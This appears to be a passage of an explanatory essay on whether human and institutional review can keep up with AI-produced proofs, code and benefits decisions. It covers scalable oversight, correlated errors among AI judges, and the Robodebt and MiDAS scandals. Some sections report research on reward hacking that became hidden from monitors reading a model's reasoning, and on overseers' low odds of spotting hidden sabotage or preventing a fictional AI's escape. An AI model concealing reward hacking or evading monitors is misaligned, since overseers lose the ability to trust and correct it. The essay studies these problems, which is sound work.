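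Software that checks proofs can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers got Lean to display a check mark beside a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean's logical rules and its compiled code gave different results when extracting one small piece of a text. The researchers used both results to prove that an empty text was not empty, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fully fixed the problem within five days. The kernel was not at fault, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions showed that this one relied on the compiler as well as the three usual axioms. A careful reader would have caught the trick from that list, but not from the check mark alone.

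### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 computer scientists had to do this kind of checking on a result that overturned a basic assumption of their field, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The hypothesis concerns a type of puzzle with a row of *n* on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a position for each of three switches, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its specified position. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

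With *n* switches, there are 2ⁿ possible settings, about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a few hundred. Researchers had found algorithms that avoid trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this growth was unavoidable. They hypothesized that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles. One algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n* would refute the hypothesis.

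On October 26 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such an algorithm, with a proof verified in Lean, and Anthropic announced a refutation at about the same time. The next day, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note checking OpenAI's formal statement. He concluded that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, although with a weaker bound on the running time than the one in the written paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider did not judge the proof itself, because he could leave that to Lean.

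Szeider also worked out that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses (switches or rules), far more than any computer could store. Neither the paper nor the check in Lean had made this clear. The formal proof establishes that the theorem is true, but people still have to work out what it is good for. The refutation changes what researchers can assume about the limits of computing, though nobody will use this algorithm to schedule flights or design chips.

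### Correct but not yet understood

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and their understanding has not kept up with what AI produces. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a China Science Daily article, that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, verify and release its AI-produced refutation of a hypothesis that had supported computer science for nearly 30 years. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the announcement. The team also planned a working group to write a proof that people could fully follow, with meetings before the end of the year and in 2027.

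Fortnow called the refutation the week's big news in his post *The Exponential Time Refutation* on *Computational Complexity*, the blog he shares with Gasarch. The proof attracted some of the best readers available, but most AI proofs will get much less attention.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to ten open problems in August. The tokens needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices, and its model then formalized each argument in Lean. One result addressed a question that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, but that he would need time to digest it. Another researcher, in *Even more on AI and math*, expected that proving the result independently would be easier than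 understanding the AI's proof. The proof looked well written but gave little intuition, and the AI had worked through complications where a person would have stopped to look for a simpler way.

On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of papers. Only some of the proofs came with a Lean version that a computer could check, as Gasarch notes, so experts had to check the others themselves. In a post collected on Planet Musings, the physicist Matt Strassler wrote that there aren't enough experts to verify all the papers and condense them into something useful. He fears that tens of thousands more could follow each month and bring the mathematical sciences to a halt. An anonymous mathematician on the same site said they had solved enough problems with AI to release ten papers in a semester, and dreaded refereeing a proportionate number. This mathematician would abolish journals and give people credit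 for explaining results to one another in person.

Machine-checked proofs would relieve the verification part of Strassler's worry if authors supplied them. They would not help much with the rest of it, because a field can accumulate far more correct theorems than its members can absorb. AI may be able to help people absorb them, too. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and got a more readable version.

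How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want from the result. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the formal proof, and the theorem will still be true next year. Programmers have more reason to worry. Even if a program passes all its tests today, it will be harder to repair, or to change when its users need something different, if nobody understands it.

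### Producing and verifying

AI has greatly increased output in all three fields, but reviewers can keep up only where they have a cheap and reliable way to test it:

| | What software can test cheaply | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether every step of a formal proof follows | Whether the statement says what its author meant, and whether the result matters |
| Software | Whether a program passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
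| Peer review | Whether references exist | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Benefits claims | Whether the AI added up the payslips correctly | Whether the AI left out something relevant |

A useful test also has to cover most of what could go wrong. Lean nearly does this for the correctness of a proof, but an editor who looks up a paper's references learns very little about whether the paper is right. And somebody has to run the test, as the made-up references showed.

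The puzzle with the switches shows that an answer can be much harder to find than to check. Finding a setting that satisfies every rule may take an enormous amount of work, but anyone can check a proposed setting by going through the rules once. A reviewer could check many such answers from an AI without knowing how it found them.

If the AI reports that no setting works, however, the reviewer may have to go through a very long proof, because nobody knows a short way to confirm this for every puzzle. Omissions in a benefits case are similarly hard to check. A clerk can confirm in seconds that a family has childcare costs if the AI gives the page of the receipt, but has to read the whole file to confirm that it contains no other deductible expenses.

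## Can AI systems do the checking?

A second AI could read the whole file and look for expenses that the first one left out. It wouldn't get bored after 200 clean claims, and it could read every file every month, raising coverage to 100% with hardly any staff time. It is harder to say how many errors it would catch, and whether the office would know.

Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*. It develops methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. As Bodkin and colleagues recount, Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. An overloaded benefits office has the first problem, since its clerks could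 judge any single claim but can't get through all of them. If the clerks then lose their skills, the office will have the second problem too, even if its AI never improves.

### Critiques, debates and smaller questions

The simplest method is a critique. One AI does the work, another AI (or the same one) lists what is wrong with it, and a person decides which objections are sound. In an early experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that a language model's critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticize code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model raised fewer of these false alarms than the model did alone.

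*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) applies the idea to an overloaded institution. Courts issue default judgments against people who never respond to a lawsuit, and someone has to check that each case meets the legal requirements. In the experiment, an AI flagged requirements that a case might not meet and cited the documents. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case, but the participants were inexperienced, so they had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

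In a *debate*, two AIs argue for competing answers. Suppose one argues that a family should get $400 a month in benefits and the other that it should get $520. Both can see the family's file. In each round, they make their case and attack what the other said in the previous round, quoting documents as evidence. After a few rounds, the clerk reads the transcript and picks a side. This appeals to a benefits office because the second AI has a reason to bring up the childcare receipt that the first one left out. If neither AI has noticed the receipt, though, it won't come up.

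The third method breaks a task into parts that a person can assess. To check a payment, the office asks whether the payslip is from July, whether the wages add up, and whether the rent matches the lease, then combines the answers. Researchers have also proposed training AI this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in *iterated amplification*, the combined answers to easier subquestions serve as the training signal for a hard question.

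These methods rest on assumptions that overload and deskilling can undermine:

| Assumption | What overload does to it | What deskilling does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging work is easier than producing it | Reviewers check only what is quick to judge | Reviewers no longer know what should be in the file |
| The judge is attentive and competent | Each verdict gets less time | Fewer people can follow the arguments |
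| The checker's errors are independent of the author's | The office uses one product for both jobs because that is simpler | Nobody notices mistakes that both systems make |
| Trusted answers exist to test the checker against | Experts have no time to write them | There are fewer experts to write them |
| The chain of checkers ends with a person who understands | That person sees only a summary of the verdicts | That person can't tell whether the verdicts make sense |

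The two right-hand columns are inferences. None of the experiments on debate below overloaded its judges or let their skills fade.

### Is judging easier than producing?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call this assumption fundamental to using weaker judges to supervise stronger AI. They tested debate with reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The researchers created a knowledge gap by letting the AI debaters, but not the judges, read the story. Debates lasted three rounds, and software marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned to the wrong answer half the time.

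| Judge | No help | One AI adviser | Debate | Could read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so debate gave people nearly all the accuracy they would have gained by reading the story. When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges reached the right answer more often in debates, but a lone adviser misled them more. Human judges could also tell when they were likely to be wrong. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. An office could use confidence to decide which claims need a slower look.

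The result depends on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Debaters could quote from a benefits file, but those quotations can't provide evidence of a job that the applicant never mentioned.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate again beat a single adviser. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters and were just less able, debate was only slightly better than letting them answer alone, or no better. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one. This suggests that much of the benefit in the story experiment came from passing on hidden facts. An overloaded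 clerk, who has no time to read the file, resembles the judges who couldn't see the story, while a deskilled clerk is more like Kenton's weakest judge.

Both experiments used 2024 models, and neither trained the debaters to win. Kenton and colleagues suspected that training the judges would also help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a use they had not tested, in which a weak judge's verdicts on debates serve as rewards for training a stronger model.

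Breaking up the task has a similar problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current methods assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but experts disagree about some parts. Its example, from AI safety research, is deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. In a benefits file, the hard part is making sure nothing has been left out. Splitting up the claim still helps if the other parts are easier to check than the whole, because the clerk then has more time for the hard part.

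### A judge with nine minutes

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. These people spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 verdicts, or at least nine minutes on each. At that pace, a clerk would need about 770 hours to judge debates on the 5,000 claims that the AI decides each month in the earlier example, compared with 1,250 hours to read each file for 15 minutes. Debate would save some time, but saving much more would require verdicts in two or three minutes, which nobody tested.

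Some shortcuts seem harmless. Kenton and colleagues found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than those who only read the transcript.

Dropping the second debater looks more dangerous, and it is also the easiest thing to drop. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that people using AI at work usually have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, like a judge with a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues tested a version in which the adviser argued for the answer it believed. On questions where judge and adviser had the same information, the adviser chose the wrong answer 16% of the time, and across their experiments judges found advisers about as convincing when they were wrong as when they were right. With an opponent present, judges were somewhat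 less accurate when the first AI was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. In an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023), many of the mistakes people made with a lone adviser arose because it withheld relevant evidence, which left them in much the same position as someone reading a summary with something missing.

A competent judge may also add less than hoped. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

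### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose that the office runs two AI checkers, and each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of what the first one lets through, and only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both and the second checker is useless. For checkers that are somewhere in between:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

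where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The earlier example had 300 AI errors a month:

| Correlation between the checkers | Share missed by both | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 31 |
| 1 | 20% | 60 |

The middle row is the realistic one, judging by how AI systems do when they grade answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave about 1,000 items to nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

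effective judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

With k = 9 judges, this comes to 2.2. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at that correlation the formula never rises above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine were right on 290. If the judges gave the same wrong answer each time they all failed, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, so it would be a serious mistake for an office to treat unanimity as proof.

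The errors that matter most to an institution are those that the checker shares with the *author*, the AI whose work it checks. These are *correlated errors*, mistakes that the two tend to make on the same cases, so that the check adds little. Suppose the checker decides each claim afresh and flags any disagreement, and that author and checker both get a share e of claims wrong. Then

share of the author's errors that the checker also gets wrong = e + ρ × (1 − e)

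If an AI author and an AI checker each get 6% of claims wrong, and their errors are independent, the checker goes wrong on only 6% of the author's errors and catches the other 94%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the checker goes wrong on 44% of the author's errors and is sure to catch only 56%, though it might catch a few more when the two are wrong in different ways. Cutting both error rates to 1% would raise the 56% only to 59%. There would be far fewer errors in total, but the checker could still miss up to 41% of them.

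### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when one model grades another. They first needed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). In its basic form the measure is

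similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so two such models that agreed on 91% of questions would score 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues used also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. Preventing a model from grading its own work is therefore not enough to avoid this bias. The researchers also compared 130 models from different developers and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They did not establish why, though harder questions explained little of the trend.

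Results from 2026 mostly agree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the leading models judged more accurately on a standard test than smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download), but they shared more of their remaining errors. The correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, close to the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini, so buying the checker from another vendor would not have helped much. Six leading judges were worth 1.9 independent ones. Adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8, because the two groups tended to fail on different items. But this figure measures only independence, and a panel with weaker members may still vote less accurately. On a second test, on safety, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and the Gemini judges were hardly more correlated than the open-weight ones.

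An AI checker may make the same errors as the system it checks, even if the two are built differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, designed for scoring, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little. Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, since the paper lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, along with unwritten conventions and shared training.

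Unwritten conventions are common in benefits work. If every clerk in an office knows that cash paid to grandparents for babysitting counts as a childcare expense, but the rule isn't in any manual, two AI systems from different companies may both leave the payments out.

### An imperfect checker that reads everything

A checker that catches 56% of errors may still be a bargain. Suppose that it reads all 5,000 decisions and also flags 5% of the correct ones by mistake, and that clerks spend 15 minutes on each flag and put right 80% of the real errors among them. (Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews works in much the same way.)

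| Arrangement | Staff hours | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks check every AI decision | 1,250 | 180 | 120 |
| Clerks check 403 decisions at random | 101 | 15 | 285 |
| A second AI checks every decision and clerks follow up its 403 flags | 101 | 134 | 166 |

With the AI checker, clerks catch nine times as many errors in 101 hours of work as they do without it. That is three-quarters of what they would find by reading every file, which would take 1,250 hours. An office that can't spare that much time would be wrong to refuse the checker because it is imperfect. Flags would also raise the share of errors among the cases clerks look at from one in seventeen to about two in five, which should make clerks less likely to approve cases carelessly.

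The arrangement fails when both systems make the same mistake. Suppose the state raises the childcare deduction in October and both AIs keep using the old amount. Hundreds of families get too little, but the two systems agree on every case, so the number of flags stays the same. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds more generally that contradictions between a model's answers can sometimes reveal its mistakes, but shared errors that are consistent with one another produce no contradictions.

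### Testing the checker

The office can find out how good its checker is only by testing it on claims whose answers it already trusts. An untested checker can be badly wrong. One of Goel and colleagues' AI judges marked 71% of a smaller model's answers correct, although that model had scored 41% when the same questions were multiple-choice with known answers. The judge marked only 67% correct for a better model from another company, which had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version, so it ranked the two models in the wrong order.

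*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains part of the inflation in AI judges' ratings. A judge will mark another model's wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrate more accurate models because they mark down correct answers that differ from their own.

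Writing trusted answers takes experienced people and time. Even with its own specialists, the Home Office couldn't settle how many of its asylum decisions met its standard. An overloaded office will want the AI to write the answers as well. The test would then miss the errors that the checker shares with the AI that wrote the answers, and the checker would get an excellent score despite making them.

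An office without trusted answers must rely on indirect signals, such as the number of flags or what an AI writes about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how such a signal can fail (quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any product, that had put pressure on the reasoning as well as the answers.

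| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that go with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved, but the solutions suggest that it got worse. If there were 100 hacks at the start and they increased in line with those features, the number a reader could have spotted from the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number that went unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

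This was one small run, and the features are only a proxy for hacking. But a benefits office could easily set up something similar. If it adjusted its claims AI every month to reduce the checker's flags, the AI might learn to decide claims better or to write files that the checker doesn't flag, and the monthly count would fall either way. SNAP's reported error rate had become misleadingly low without any AI.

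### Where the chain ends

If one AI checks another, somebody still has to check the checker. One proposal is a chain in which people verify an AI of modest ability, that AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such chains would work. They set AI overseers against AI opponents in four games and measured how results varied with the models' general ability. From the fitted trends, they estimated the overseer's chances when the opponent is 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. A gap that large means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven.

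| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so if three steps each work 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Success also fell further as the overall gap grew.

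These are rough extrapolations from simple games. The opponents were acting on instructions, and much of the sabotage would have been obvious to a person. They were also trying to win, whereas an AI that overlooks a childcare receipt isn't trying to hide the mistake. A benefits office can buy a checker as capable as its claims AI, so there is no capability gap between them. But the most capable checkers seem to share the most errors with a capable AI author, while checkers that make different errors tend to be weaker. A mixed panel, like the one with the open-weight judges, is a reasonable compromise.

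Bodkin and colleagues report "no documented case" of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. Simpler forms of AI review, such as Anthropic's automatic code reviews, are already routine. At OpenAI, roon wrote that he and his colleagues have no real choice but to ask a second instance of Astra, the company's own model, to read what the first produced. This is only one person's account, but an author and a checker that are the same model are likely to share many errors.

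It also describes a chain that may not end with anyone who understands the work. A manager who receives the last AI's verdict can approve it in seconds, and an overloaded manager probably will. A manager who has also stopped reading the code or claims cannot tell whether a clean verdict means the work has no errors or the checkers missed them. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to extend *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output.

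## Can appeals, auditors, courts and the press catch what institutions miss?

If a benefits office's claims AI and its AI checker both overlook a family's childcare receipt, the family can still appeal. An auditor might select the file, or a reporter might hear the same complaint from several families. These outside checks sometimes work well. Independent inspectors found faulty letters that the VA's checklist missed, and a campaign group's questions revealed the failure rate of the Home Office's asylum summaries.

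Each outside check depends on something that delegation can take away:

| Outside check | How it finds errors | What it needs | How delegation can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | A judge looks at a disputed decision afresh | A person who knows they were wronged and appeals in time | People can't see the summary or rule behind the decision |
| Auditors and ombudsmen | They examine samples, records and complaints | Access to records, and honest answers | Staff may not know why the system did what it did |
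| Courts | Lawyers attack each other's case, and a judge can rule against a whole practice | Money, legal expertise and a claimant who persists | Proving a pattern may take technical experts as well |
| The press | Reporters gather accounts from victims and insiders | Sources who have noticed something, and time to investigate | Fewer employees handle cases, so fewer can report a problem |

Appeals correct few errors directly. Suppose that half of the 320 errors the benefits office misses each month leave families with too little money. If half of those 160 families notice, a quarter of those who notice appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed, then appeals correct 12 of the 320 errors.

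The 20 families who appeal could still expose the other 300 errors if most of those families had the same problem with childcare costs and somebody reviewed their cases together. In Australia and Michigan, judges identified what was wrong with an automated system long before the government stopped using it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, divided evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and spent the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits. The scheme would divide $26,000 by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. Although the person had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, it would treat $1,000 in each of those fortnights as undeclared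 income.

The Department of Human Services then asked the person to explain the discrepancy, and raised a debt if they didn't. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than officials had assumed. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

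Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The same year, lawyers at a second department, responsible for social security policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016.

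The public argued instead about whether the scheme had a 20% error rate. Critics inferred that rate because about 80% of the people who received a first letter in the second half of 2016 ended up with a debt. The department denied it. But the 80% included people whose debts were based on averaging, so neither side could work out from these figures how often the scheme was wrong.

In 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, began to overturn debts based on averaging. One of them, Terry Carney, concluded in March 2017 that averaged tax data could not prove that anyone owed a debt. He ruled the scheme unlawful four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. But hearings at this level were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal by the department would have made the question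 public, but it did not appeal or tell other tribunal members about the rulings. Each ruling helped only one person, and the department kept averaging other people's income.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was better placed to examine the scheme as a whole and began to do so in January 2017. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false explanation. Ministers and departments later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

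In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on whether Robodebt was legal, but removed it after the head of the department objected. The privacy regulator carried out three assessments, but all were too narrow to matter. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission into the scheme later found that the Ombudsman's office had failed to expose the maladministration and that "it took litigation to do that".

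Two women sued in 2019. Days after the first, Ms Masterton, filed her case, the department recalculated her debt. It tried to keep the court from ruling on averaging in either case. But the lawsuits led the department to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that its use of averaging did not comply with the law. In November, ministers announced that they would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

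It took several more years to establish what officials had known. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a A$112 million settlement. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. New evidence from the royal commission then led to a second settlement. According to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Justice Beach approved another A$475 million in June 2026, which about 125,000 people will share.

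The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. Instead, it cost about A$565 million more than it saved, even before the second settlement. Some of the harm was irreversible. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide which claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in under two years, and a state review found that 93% of the findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

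People often quote the 93% as the error rate for all the cases, but it applies only to the roughly 22,000 that the computer decided alone, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. People had taken some part in about 28,000 others. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) said that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the ones it had reviewed so far that year. If that rate held for the rest, the totals would be:

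| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% | about 20,900 |
| Some human involvement | about 28,000 | 47.5% | about 13,300 |
| Both | about 50,400 | 68% | about 34,200 |

This fits the figure of more than 34,000 people in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018). A later estimate from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) is about 40,000. Nearly half of the findings in the second row were wrong too, which is a reason to be wary of relying on a human in the loop. The comparison doesn't show how many errors people prevented, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

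Judges who heard claimants' appeals noticed the problem within months. In April 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton blamed a finding of fraud on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology. Judges mentioned the data problem in many other appeal decisions. The agency still let the computer decide cases alone until August 2015.

Many of the accused never reached a judge. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who learned from a letter that she owed more than $13,000. She did not know that thousands of others were getting similar letters.

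The auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings in the appeals that did take place. Appealed cases are often unrepresentative, but the later review upheld a similar share of the computer's findings, 7%. Anyone at the agency who had tallied the appeals could have suspected that something was badly wrong.

The agency had little financial reason to look for errors. Michigan law set a 400% penalty, so a person accused of wrongly taking $2,500 would owe $12,500. A state fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

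The full review happened because Congressman Sander Levin pressed for it. Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, also helped expose the false accusations, and the governor put him in charge of the agency in 2019, Bridge Michigan reported.

### How long correction took

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | October 2013 |
| Early ruling that found fault with the system itself | March 2017, after 20 months | April 2014, after 7 months |
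| End of the practice | November 2019, 32 months after the ruling | August 2015, 15 months after the ruling |
| Compensation | A$112 million in 2021 and A$475 million in 2026 | $20 million, after a wait of nearly nine years |

Robodebt's central step was simple division and MiDAS applied coded rules, so neither system was modern AI. A language model that read people's payslips could have avoided Robodebt's mistake of averaging.

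How each government used its system is more relevant to language models than the technology itself, because an agency could use a language model in the same way. Both governments made accusations faster than people could contest them and left the accused to prove their innocence. When an appeal succeeded, they treated the error as limited to that person's case.

Outside bodies may find a language model's errors harder to trace than those caused by averaging. Once Carney had shown that averaging could not prove one debt, the same reasoning applied to every debt based on it. But if an AI misreads one person's file, a judge can't infer that it misread the next person's. Somebody would have to compare many cases to find a pattern, and the agency would hold the records.

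### When appeals are overloaded too

Britain's immigration and asylum tribunal hears appeals from people the Home Office has refused. It had 79,000 open cases in March 2025, 81% more than a year before. By the end of June 2026 it had 156,000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Between April and June, the tribunal closed 17,000 cases but received 22,000 new ones. At that pace, it would need more than two years to clear the backlog even with no new appeals.

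Much of this work came from the Home Office's effort to clear its own backlog. Open asylum appeals rose from 6,319 in June 2022 to 87,450 in March 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system*. Part of the backlog has therefore moved from the Home Office to the body that checks its decisions.

The tribunal's legal officers, who prepare cases for judges, can't keep up. EIN's *Review of digital reform of tribunals highlights challenges for Immigration and Asylum* reproduces an official review which found that one team of 20 had 19,000 outstanding tasks, or 950 each. The team could prioritize a case only if someone faced a clear risk of immediate harm. Officers also spent time checking the Home Office's paperwork and sorting out evidence from people without lawyers.

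Asylum appeals now take an average of 72 weeks. Someone refused in May 2026, just after the AI summaries came into general use, could expect a result around September 2027. If the summaries were causing wrong refusals, caseworkers might use them for well over a year before many appeals exposed the problem. Even then, a judge might not link the errors to the summaries, because the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it used AI.

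Some errors will never reach a judge. Judges decided only 45% of the cases the tribunal closed between April and June 2026. Appellants or the Home Office ended others early, and the tribunal struck out 17% because nobody had paid the fee. Judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided. That is high enough to make the delays matter, though it isn't the Home Office's error rate, since appellants are self-selected and may bring new evidence.

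Benefit appeals have a similar problem. Open cases reached 129,000 in June 2026, up 63% in a year, and claimants won 60% of those that went to a hearing. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* reports that the backlog across the main kinds of appeal against government decisions stood at a record of nearly 330,000 in early 2026.

This backlog fell from 313,000 in 2013 to 140,000 in 2014 after legal and procedural reforms. Reforms can shorten a backlog by helping judges decide more cases or by making it harder to appeal, but making it harder to appeal leaves more errors undiscovered. The government has introduced a 24-week timetable for some asylum appeals, according to Right to Remain's *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable*. The Home Office also plans a new body of assessors to decide asylum appeals, with some hearings in 2027. How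 well the assessors check the Home Office's decisions will depend partly on how independent they are of it.

### Invented cases in court

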